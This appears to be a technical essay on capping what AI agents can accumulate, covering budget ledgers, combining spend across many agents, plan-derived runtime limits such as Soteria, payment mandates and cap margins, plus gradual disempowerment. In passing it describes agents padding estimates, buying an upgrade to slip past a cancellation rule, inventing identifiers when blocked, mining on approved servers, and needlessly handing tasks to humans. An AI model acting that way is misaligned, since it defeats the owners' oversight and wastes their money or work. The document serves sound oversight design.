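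Khan's own version is written in Rust and treats a budget as an object that the program can't copy. Once a parent agent splits its budget between two sub-agents, the compiler rejects any program that tries to spend from the original again. Khan acknowledges that an ordinary counter with a lock limits spending just as well, but a programmer can forget the lock. The compiler's check works only inside a single program, and none of the 21 projects is written in Rust.

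Sub-agents on separate computers have a further problem, because messages between them can go missing. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a parent may make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B. These are the events under two different rules:

| Event | Refund after a timeout | Keep uncertain payments charged |
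|---|---|---|
| B makes its payment | 1 payment made | 1 payment made |
| A sends its payment, but the reply gets lost | Outcome unknown | Outcome unknown |
| The parent stops waiting for A | Takes back A's allowance and gives it to B | Leaves A's allowance charged |
| B tries to pay again | 2 payments made | Refused |
| A's first payment turns out to have gone through | 3 payments made | 2 payments made |

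Under the first rule, every step looks reasonable and the allowances never add up to more than two, but the rule wrongly treats a missing reply as a failed payment. A longer timeout doesn't fix this, because the parent still can't tell a failed payment from one whose reply is slow.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a ledger in which every unit of budget is always in exactly one of six states:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

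Budget is in transit while it moves from one agent to another, and reserved once an agent has set it aside for a payment. It goes into quarantine when the payment may have been sent but nobody knows the outcome. A receipt moves it to committed. The parent can make it available again only with proof that the payment service never accepted the request and will reject it if it arrives late. If neither a receipt nor proof arrives, the parent can write the amount off as forfeited but can't spend it.

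To stay safe, the price-comparison agent must treat $150 as unavailable if three $50 data purchases get no response, even if all three failed. Similarly, if two workers lose contact with each other while one payment remains, neither can safely make it unless the parent has already assigned it to one of them.

Scoped credentials can't replace a ledger for the same reason. An agent can give two sub-agents copies of a token that permits one kind of payment. Neither copy permits more than the original, but both sub-agents may then spend the same last dollar.

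Zhu and Wang proved that their method keeps spending within the budget, and they tested it with deliberate crashes, lost replies and duplicated messages, but not in a working business. The proof assumes that every payment passes through a gateway where its maximum cost is known, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent with its own payment card.

### Forty agents with $168 to spare

Even perfect bookkeeping would not remove the original surplus. Suppose a company runs forty price-comparison agents, one for each kind of product, each with its own team, cloud project and plan reviewer.

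| | One agent | Forty agents |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly allowance | $500 | $20,000 |
| Stated budget for the first month | $332 | $13,280 |
| Unallocated in the first month | $168 | $6,720 |
| Prepaid credit after a year, if the agents put all their unallocated money into it | $2,148 | $85,920 |

None of this violates the conservation rule, because forty allowances of $500 add up to the $20,000 that the company granted. The rule limits only the total, whether or not each part of it was necessary. Each reviewer has seen $168 of spare money and may reasonably have decided it wasn't worth disputing. Each meter has stayed below $500. The finance department sees the combined bill, but it doesn't have the forty plans, so it can't tell which spending they covered.

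If every agent uses its spare money to rent two more servers, the company goes from 80 servers to 160. The agents don't need to coordinate. If they all run on the same model with nearly the same instructions, a reason that leads one of them to rent servers will probably lead the rest to do the same.

The total can grow over many runs in the same way. Say an agent starts a new run every week, and each run leaves behind stored files that cost $15 a month. The owner takes an inventory at the end of every run but ignores any increase under $20. Each inventory shows an increase of only $15, because the files from earlier runs were already there when the run started. After 52 runs, the storage costs $780 a month. The owner would notice sooner by also comparing each inventory with one from a fixed date, such as 1 January.

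Adding up the figures can also reveal a change that is too small to see in any one agent. Suppose each agent's monthly spending normally varies with a standard deviation of $20, and all forty start spending $15 more than before. For a single agent, $15 is less than one standard deviation, so a monitor would be right to ignore it. For the whole group, the increase is 40 × $15 = $600. If the agents' spending varies independently, the standard deviation of the total is

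$20 × √40 ≈ $126

and the increase is almost five standard deviations, which is hard to miss. This works less well if the agents' costs rise and fall together, as they might in the holiday shopping season. In the extreme case where they move in step, the standard deviation of the total is $800, and the $600 disappears into it again.

### How banks add up cash deposits

Banks have dealt for decades with small amounts that add up to a large one. In the United States, a bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report make several smaller deposits instead. The federal regulation *Aggregation*, published in the eCFR, counters the simplest form of this by requiring a bank to count all its domestic branches as one institution. The bank must also treat deposits made on the same business day as a single deposit if it knows they are by or for the same person.

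The hard part is deciding who counts as the same person. The US Treasury's financial crime agency, FinCEN, gives examples in *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012). If one person puts $5,000 into a personal account and $6,000 into an employer's account on the same day, and the bank knows about both deposits, it has to report $11,000. But the bank presumes that two companies with the same owner are independent, and doesn't add their deposits together. It can drop that presumption if, for instance, the companies share staff and premises or keep paying each other's bills.

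A daily total doesn't combine deposits made on different days, so someone who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday triggers no automatic report. Splitting cash to avoid reports is still illegal, and the definition quoted in *Appendix G* of the FFIEC's manual for US bank examiners covers any amounts, at any number of banks, over any number of days. The manual also tells banks to look into the customer's history before assuming that those two deposits break the law.

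Banks therefore need two controls, a fixed threshold and a search for patterns. According to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005), they must have systems that can detect splitting even when no daily total passes $10,000. They must report suspected splitting that involves at least $5,000. Applying the fixed threshold to deposits over a longer period would catch the Monday and Wednesday deposits automatically, but it would also catch a shop that honestly pays in $2,500 every working day.

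There is also no agreement on the right threshold. In September 2026, FinCEN renewed an order that requires certain money-transfer and currency-exchange businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The order also encourages them to report customers who seem to be splitting cash to stay below that figure (National Law Review, *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, 2026). Two weeks later, the Treasury Secretary told a House panel that the administration was moving towards looser reporting requirements for banks (Hill, *Bessent Teases Higher AML Reporting Thresholds For Banks*, 2026).

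A lower threshold makes splitting more work. Someone with $100,000 in cash needs 11 deposits of up to $9,900 to stay under the standard threshold, but 102 deposits of up to $990 to stay under the border one. That deters a person who has to stand in a queue, but it would hardly slow down an agent that can make 102 online purchases in a few minutes. An owner therefore can't expect small limits on single purchases to restrain total spending much unless something also adds the purchases up.

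Splitting deposits is an offence only if the person means to avoid a report, so the comparison doesn't hold for the forty agents, which aren't trying to avoid anything. An investigator would correctly find them innocent. For agents, it is better to control their combined total than their motives.

### Reliance, reputation and market position

All these methods need a quantity that can be added up. Influence mostly has no unit, and it can grow while every number in the plan stays the same. Suppose 20 shops use the comparison site to set their own prices in January, and their number grows by 20% a month. A year later, 20 × 1.2¹² ≈ 178 shops do so. The stated monthly budget is still about $320, and a reviewer who compares the latest plan with the previous one finds nothing new to question.

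Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect reputation to build up in much this way once agents trade with one another (*Virtual Agent Economies*, 2025). An agent with a record of useful work can charge more and attract more work. They also cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users. An agent could therefore grow richer over many approved runs just by doing its job well.

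They mostly regard reputation as useful. An agent with a good reputation has a reason not to cheat, which may matter more than any single fine. An owner wouldn't want to limit how trustworthy an agent can become. The worry is that customers become too dependent to leave easily, even if the service gets worse.

Part of a reputation could be counted. Tomašev and colleagues suggest digital credentials, such as a marketplace's signed statement that a seller has completed its sales. But the number of completed sales doesn't show how many customers the seller has or how easily they could go elsewhere. For the comparison site, it would be more useful to count the shops that would have to stop changing prices if it went down, and to estimate how long each would need to find a replacement. If 178 shops needed three days each, the total would be 534 shop-days without price changes. This measure is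 crude, but a reviewer could at least see it rise from one plan to the next.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the same concern to a whole society. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have some reason to keep people fairly content.

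If AI systems take over most of this work, that reason weakens. Companies and states that insist on human involvement may lose out to competitors that don't, which gives each of them an incentive to hand over a little more of the work to AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future this way. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, even if each one did what its owner asked.

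The last point is the troubling one for plan review and metering. Every plan might deserve its approval and every meter might be accurate, but the total could still be something nobody would have approved.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the trend through indicators such as AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. The spending figure depends on what counts as supervision. The forty agents' unsupervised spending is up to $20,000 a month if a person must approve each purchase for it to count as supervised, but at most $7,200 if an approved plan is enough, since each agent has $180 unallocated in every month after the first. Kulveit and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often have no outside reference point for judging how well an economy or a state serves people.

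Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not notice and stop the change, because growth and better services could hide it and companies profiting from AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion. They also argue that institutions might not keep each other in check, because influence between them can work against the public as easily as for it. Their example is the tobacco industry's decades of pressure on governments and culture. Fixing one institution can also overload another. For example, if the state supports people whose jobs AI has taken, they come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

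Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is too smooth because it includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out feedback that would slow the process. People interpret new technology, organise against it and fight over it, often before it has had its full effect. Many historical trends have also reversed. Jedlička doesn't find this reassuring, since the expectation of powerful AI could itself set off a major social conflict.

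Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and give reasons to think it would fail, so the charge that they ignore it is too strong. But their reasons are arguments about incentives, and neither side has measured how strong the resistance would be. Much depends on whether people notice their dependence while they can still end it easily. A shopkeeper who knows that one website sets the prices for 178 shops might keep a second source, but someone has to count the shops before the shopkeeper can know this.

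### What it would take to know the total

The first requirement is a way to tell which agents belong together. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent a digital identifier with which it can sign its transactions. One type they recommend for temporary tasks is disposable, and an agent can create it without registering anywhere, so an agent that took a new identifier for every run would start each time with a total of zero. They discuss the related problem of one party inventing many identities to claim more than its share, and suggest requiring proof that a distinct person is behind each account.

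Resource limits require an identifier that can be traced to the agent's owner. A company's agents should probably count as one agent unless someone shows that they are independent. Banks presume the opposite about companies with a common owner, treating them as separate unless someone shows that they are connected. The presumptions differ because separate companies often have separate interests, whereas the forty agents share a payer.

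The agents also need a common ledger that records both what each plan said the agent needed and what the agent spent, because the unallocated $6,720 is the difference between the allowances and the plans. It should include stocks such as servers and credit, and the remaining instalments on contracts that outlast a run. Each kind of resource needs its own column. Zhu and Wang don't allow one kind to substitute for another unless someone has approved a conversion, so an agent can't make up for an extra server by spending less on data. The ledger would still not show new uses of equipment that the company already pays for, such as ROME's mining.

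Then someone has to be responsible for the total and have the power to change it. With the forty plans side by side, that person could replace the separate surpluses with one shared reserve. The revised first-month plan needed $332 in an ordinary month and up to $160 more in a bad one. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of a bad month, independently of the others. On average four agents will need the extra money, and the chance that more than eight will need it is about 1.5%. A reserve of 8 × $160 = $1,280 would therefore nearly always be enough:

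| | Separate allowances | Shared reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Granted for the stated budgets | $13,280 | $13,280 |
| Extra money | $6,720 | $1,280 |
| Total | $20,000 | $14,560 |

The calculation fails if bad months coincide. In a busy shopping season, all forty agents might each need the $160 at once, for a total of $6,400. The person in charge would then have to enlarge the reserve beforehand or let some sites run slowly. A shared reserve also needs a limit per agent, because a single agent in a loop could otherwise empty it.

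Nobody has that authority over agents that belong to different companies. Tomašev and colleagues note that no single party may be able to see the whole of such a system. They want regulators to be able to punish bad actors and revoke their credentials, and they raise the possibility of banning transactions with unregistered agents. They expect other AI agents to do much of the monitoring, under rules that people set, because agents may trade too fast for people to follow.

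## Turning an approved plan into limits on its execution

The reviewer of the price-comparison plan approved $332 for an ordinary month, but the spending cap is still $500 because the owner set it separately. The owner can instead derive the limits from the approved plan, so the agent can buy only what the reviewer approved.

A program can do most of the conversion. For each step, it needs a list of permitted actions, a budget and a matching credential. The revised plan, with its worst-case bound of $492, would give these limits:

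| Step | Permitted actions | Budget | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register the domain | Buy one named domain, once | $12 | Registrar's token, which expires the same day |
| Rent servers | Start two servers of the $60 model | $120 | Host's token, with a quota of two servers |
| Buy data | Make up to six $50 purchases from one seller | $300 | Payment authorisation for that seller only |
| Respond to traffic | Buy caching or start one more server | $60 | Issued only when traffic passes a set level |

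Before each purchase, a gateway finds the step it belongs to, confirms that the action is on that step's list, and checks that the step's remaining budget covers the purchase.

Of the $160 that an ordinary month doesn't need, the agent can spend $100 only on buying data again and $60 only on extra capacity. Before releasing the money, the gateway needs its own evidence that a batch was incomplete or that traffic is high. Otherwise the agent could get the money just by reporting a problem.

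If the agent tries something outside the table, the gateway can refuse that one action, stop the run, or pause it while the agent submits a revised plan. The gateway should still allow any action that releases a resource. Suppose the agent is moving its site and reaches a limit just after renting two new servers. If the gateway then blocks every action, including deleting the two old servers, the owner pays for all four.

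### Soteria

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) builds and tests a system that combines plan checking with runtime limits, although the limits come from company policies rather than budgets. A language model first turns the written policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools into formal rules, which people check and correct. For each task, a model then writes a plan as a graph whose points are stages of the task. Each arrow between stages is a step with at most one tool call, and a condition called a guard determines when the agent may take it.

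Suppose a passenger wants to cancel a flight reservation. In one plan, the agent looks up the reservation, checks whether the passenger booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it if so. But the airline's policy also requires the agent to check that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip. The plan omits this check, so Soteria's verifier rejects it before the agent calls any tool and reports which rule the plan would break. The model can revise the plan up to eight times.

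The verifier checks that every tool call has valid inputs, that the agent can't get stuck partway, and that every path through the plan obeys the rules. It also rejects any plan that loops back to an earlier stage, which would keep a budget reviewer's worst-case bound finite. If no version of the plan passes every check, the agent starts with the best one.

During the run, a monitor checks each proposed call against the rules and the record of earlier calls, and blocks any call that would break a rule. The agent can then consult the plan, which Soteria displays as a flowchart of the remaining steps, and look for another permitted route. When the task ends, the monitor checks that the agent has done everything the rules require, such as rereading a file after writing it.

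By default, the plan is only a guide. If the passenger also asks about a different reservation, the agent may look it up even if that call isn't in the plan, since no rule forbids it. Soteria also has a strict mode, which allows only the calls in the plan and so would block the lookup.

The choice of mode affects what an agent can accumulate. In the default mode, the price-comparison agent could rent an unplanned third server unless somebody had written a rule about servers, while strict mode would prevent the rental. An owner could reasonably apply strict mode to actions that acquire something and let the agent look things up freely.

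The evaluation covered 207 tasks: 50 in airline service, 114 in online retail, and 43 longer jobs such as managing files and editing documents. With each of four models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6), Soteria completed every task run without breaking a rule, a conformance rate of 100%. Agents with no safeguard, a language model as judge, or one of two rule-based monitors did not exceed 93% on any set of tasks.

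The score is perfect partly because the monitor blocks calls using the same rules the researchers used for scoring. The researchers also corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

The gains in completed work are more informative. Soteria's success rate, which counts only tasks that the agent finished without a violation, was 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points above the best alternative for each model and set of tasks, and about 1.7 times as high on average. The largest gain was for Claude Opus 4.6 on the retail tasks, from 46.5% to 90.4%. Without a plan, that model often gathered all the information it needed and then passed the customer to a human instead of making the change.

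The results on longer jobs were more mixed. With no safeguard, Opus finished 30.2% of them, but it finished only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it finished 18.6%.

He, Desai and colleagues also added Soteria's parts one at a time on the airline tasks:

| Version | GPT-5.4-mini: violations | GPT-5.4-mini: success | Gemini 3 Flash: violations | Gemini 3 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
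| Unchecked plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
| Plan checked in advance | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| Checked plan using ready-made parts | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| Same, with the monitor | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Checking the plan in advance prevented few violations by itself. Some plans never passed all the checks, and the agent could depart from those that did. Adding the monitor accounted for most of the improvement.

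The researchers didn't test Soteria's monitor without a plan, so the table can't show how much the plan helps an agent recover after a block. The closest comparison is with AgentSpec, a monitor that had the same rules but no plan. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, with fewer planning attempts than in the main test, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

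These benchmarks test whether agents comply with policy, not how many resources they accumulate. Most of the 98 rules concern the order of actions and the validity of inputs. A few limit quantities, such as three gift cards per booking or 500 copies of a program per request, but none applies to the total an agent acquires over a run, so an agent could request 500 copies of one program and then 500 of another without breaking the limit.

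Soteria's rules could still let an unplanned purchase through. In one case, an agent with no safeguard upgraded a reservation to business class so that it would qualify for cancellation. The rules would have made the agent check for flown flights first, but none of them forbids buying an upgrade to qualify. To prevent this, an owner would need a budget for each step, or strict mode.

### Checking whole plans and single actions

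Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found that advance checks and runtime checks have opposite weaknesses. An advance check can cover every path through a plan, but only if the plan is finite and exists before the run. Most deployed agents choose their next steps as results come in. A runtime check can handle such agents, but when it approves the fifth action, it can't judge a sixth that the agent hasn't chosen yet. The survey therefore recommends runtime monitoring for agents that plan as they go.

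Blocking single actions can leave an agent with no way to finish. In one study in the survey, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. The survey calls this loss the "verifier tax". When blocked, the agents invented customer identifiers and tried other forbidden routes. The study used two open-weight models on one benchmark, and nobody has replicated its figures, so Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating.

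They also found that no system in their review could replace a blocked series of steps in a plan with a checked alternative, although one system could replace a single action. Soteria can partly do this, since a blocked agent can take another branch of a plan that has already passed the checks.

Both kinds of check depend on correct rules. On one benchmark in the survey, GPT-4o translated written tasks into a formal planning language with valid syntax 96.1% of the time, but with the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The model is old, but a checker could still approve a plan against the wrong rule. Budgets are probably easier to translate than policies, because "at most $300 to this seller" leaves little to interpret, while a policy such as "respond if traffic is very high" requires somebody to choose a number.

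### Signed payment authorisations

Payment systems for agents already turn a user's instruction into a limit on later purchases. Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. The agent drafts an "open mandate", which lists the conditions for a purchase. The user sees the draft on a screen that no language model controls, signs it, and can then leave.

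When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs a "closed mandate" for that purchase. The seller checks the mandate against the user's conditions on what the agent may buy. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, checks the conditions on the payment. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary program code, rather than a language model, to make these checks. It also recommends letting an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

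AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets out the conditions a user can place on payments, including a total budget, a range for each payment, permitted payees, dates, and how often the agent may pay. The credential provider keeps a running total and refuses any payment that would push the total over the budget. The price-comparison agent's owner could sign a mandate for data purchases from one seller, with at most $50 per payment, six payments and $300 in total. The owner would have to allow payments on demand, because a limit of one payment a week would block a second purchase if a batch arrived incomplete.

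Long contracts can still get past these limits. The agent could sign the 36-month database contract and pay each $90 instalment under a mandate for 12 monthly payments of up to $100. The credential provider would refuse the thirteenth payment, but the owner would still owe it. Dakota, a payment product for agents, counts a scheduled payment before the money leaves, but against the budget for the month it is due. Each instalment could therefore fit within that month's budget, so the owner would still need a commitment ledger.

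Critics of AP2 point out that a signature protects only what the user signed. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, note that a dishonest seller or a compromised tool can feed the agent false information before it drafts the mandate, so the user may sign conditions that don't match what they wanted. The researchers list 48 threats to the current version of AP2 and rate eight as high-risk. They demonstrated all eight, but on a system they built themselves, because they found no complete public deployment to test. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) makes the same criticism of an earlier version of AP2.

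The criticism applies to any limit that comes from an approved plan. If the agent pads its estimate of the resources a step needs and the reviewer misses it, the gateway will enforce the padded estimate as the limit.

Valid steps can also combine into a transaction that the user never authorised. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) models AP2 and three other protocols mathematically and reports 40 previously undocumented problems, besides 46 known or test cases. Many such problems appear only when an agent retries a payment, reuses a credential or runs several sessions at once. For each violation retained, the paper identifies the missing link between steps, such as a check that the payment and the delivered service match, and shows that adding it restores the intended property.

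*Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking industry body BIAN, objects that AP2 records a payment but not who approved the limit or which policy allowed it. BIAN is promoting its own protocol, and its comparison uses the terms of AP2's first version, but this information is still useful to record. If an owner stores the approved plan and the approver's name with each limit, someone can later find out why the agent was able to spend the money.

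### How much margin to allow

A cap at exactly the estimated cost stops the agent whenever anything goes wrong. A common remedy is to multiply the estimate by a fixed factor. For an estimate of $332, a factor of 1.1 gives a cap of $365.20, and 1.5 gives $498.

To compare them, suppose each of the four data batches has a 5% chance of arriving incomplete, independently of the others. Traffic is low in 80% of months, higher in 15% and very high in 5%. The agent responds exactly as its plan allows, with at most two repeat purchases a month. Under the $365.20 cap, it can pay for the $25 caching service but not for a $50 repeat purchase or a $60 server. The chance that an honest month stays within the cap is therefore

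0.95⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 77%

The first part is the chance that all four batches arrive complete, and the second is the chance that traffic isn't very high. The cap interrupts the other 23% of honest months.

The same method gives the results for other factors:

| Factor | Cap | Honest months interrupted | Unneeded money in an ordinary month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $332.00 | 35% | $0 |
| 1.1 | $365.20 | 23% | $33.20 |
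| 1.2 | $398.40 | 5% | $66.40 |
| 1.3 | $431.60 | 2% | $99.60 |
| 1.5 | $498.00 | 0% | $166.00 |

At 1.5, an agent that follows the plan never hits the cap, because the plan can't cost more than $492. But in an ordinary month the agent could rent two extra servers and still be $46 under the cap.

The factor should depend on how much an interruption costs. Moving from 1.1 to 1.2 prevents about 0.18 interruptions a month and puts at most another $33.20 at risk. Even if the agent wastes all of that money, the change pays for itself when an interruption costs more than about $187. Moving from 1.2 to 1.5 prevents only about 0.05 interruptions a month and puts another $99.60 at risk, so on the same assumption an interruption would have to cost more than about $2,060 to justify the change. For a small website, 1.2 looks better than 1.1 or 1.5.

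These calculations treat all spare money alike. With a separate budget for each step, the AI never hits a limit in a month when it honestly follows the plan, and an ordinary month has no spare money. An overall factor applied to the budget is a substitute for knowing what might go wrong.

Some steps need a limit set at a multiple of the estimate, because nobody can list the reasons their resource use varies. A server has a known price, so its limit needs almost no margin. But token use varies so much between runs of the same task that even a limit of 1.5 times the estimate could stop many legitimate runs. An owner should base the token limit on token use in earlier runs.

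Setting the spending limit at a multiple of the agent's estimate also rewards padding. If the multiple is 1.5, an agent that adds $20 to its estimate raises its limit by $30. With a fixed dollar margin, the limit would rise by only $20.

### When the plan changes

The main objection to this approach is that agents change their plans too often. An agent may discover that a data seller has changed its file format, or that a cheaper host has become available. If every change requires a person's approval, the agent will spend much of its time waiting, and the person will probably start approving changes without reading them.

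One reply is that only changes in resources need a person's approval. The agent can rewrite its code, check shops in a different order or buy Friday's data on Thursday without asking. A program can compare the revised plan with the approved limits and send the plan to the owner only if it exceeds one.

For money, the program has to include what the agent has already spent:

spent so far + most the remaining steps can cost ≤ approved total

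Dakota follows this principle by continuing to count past spending towards the overall limit when a user changes an agent's spending rules. If the agent has spent $400 when the user approves a new total of $550, it can spend another $150. Without that rule, an agent could restore its whole budget by revising its plan.

The overall total isn't enough by itself. Suppose the agent gives up its traffic response and asks for a third repeat purchase of data. The worst case falls from $492 to

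$12 + $120 + 7 × $50 = $482

The revision would pass a check on the total, even though the data step's budget would grow from $300 to $350. The owner might want to know why the seller keeps sending incomplete batches. A safer rule requires approval if any step's budget, list of permissions, set of payees, final number of servers or length of commitment grows.

This rule also applies to some changes that save money. If the agent finds another seller with the same data for $180, it needs a new account and a new payee. A one-year server contract would lower its monthly bill but increase its commitment. If it finds a host that rents the same servers by the month for $45, the owner should approve the new host and also reduce the server budget from $120 to $90, so that the agent doesn't keep $30 it doesn't need for any step.

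Small increases need care too. An owner might let the program approve any revision that raises the cost by no more than 5%. If the program compares each revision with the previous one, ten revisions could raise $332 to

$332 × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ $541

The program should compare every revision with the last plan a person approved, so that automatic increases can add at most 5% in total.

In AP2, if a seller or credential provider can't tell whether a purchase meets the user's conditions, it can return an "unresolved constraint" error and ask the user to approve that purchase. The owner of the price-comparison agent could approve a single $50 payment in the same way while the rest of the service keeps running.

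Soteria provides some evidence that programs can check revised plans quickly. It wrote a new plan after every customer message in the airline and retail tests, and the median planning time in the airline tests was under three seconds with all four models. When GPT-5.4-mini could use ready-made parts, 65 of 68 plans passed every check within the allowed attempts. However, the extra planning raised the average cost of an airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 from $0.32 to $0.80. The tests also don't show how often a new plan would have needed more resources, so we don't know how many revisions would still go to a person.

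The margin affects that number. If forty price-comparison agents each had the honest costs above and a single cap, a factor of 1.1 would produce about nine interruptions a month, and a factor of 1.2 about two. The owner can read nine requests carefully, but for agents with shorter tasks and thousands of runs, the same percentages would produce far more than one person could assess.

The reply works best for money, permissions and contracts, because a program can compare them. It works less well when the agent changes how it uses something it already has. Comparing resource totals would have missed ROME's mining, for example. The approved plan needs to specify each server's purpose, and a change of purpose should count as a new request even when the cost stays the same. A monitor would still have to detect any change the agent made without submitting a revised plan.
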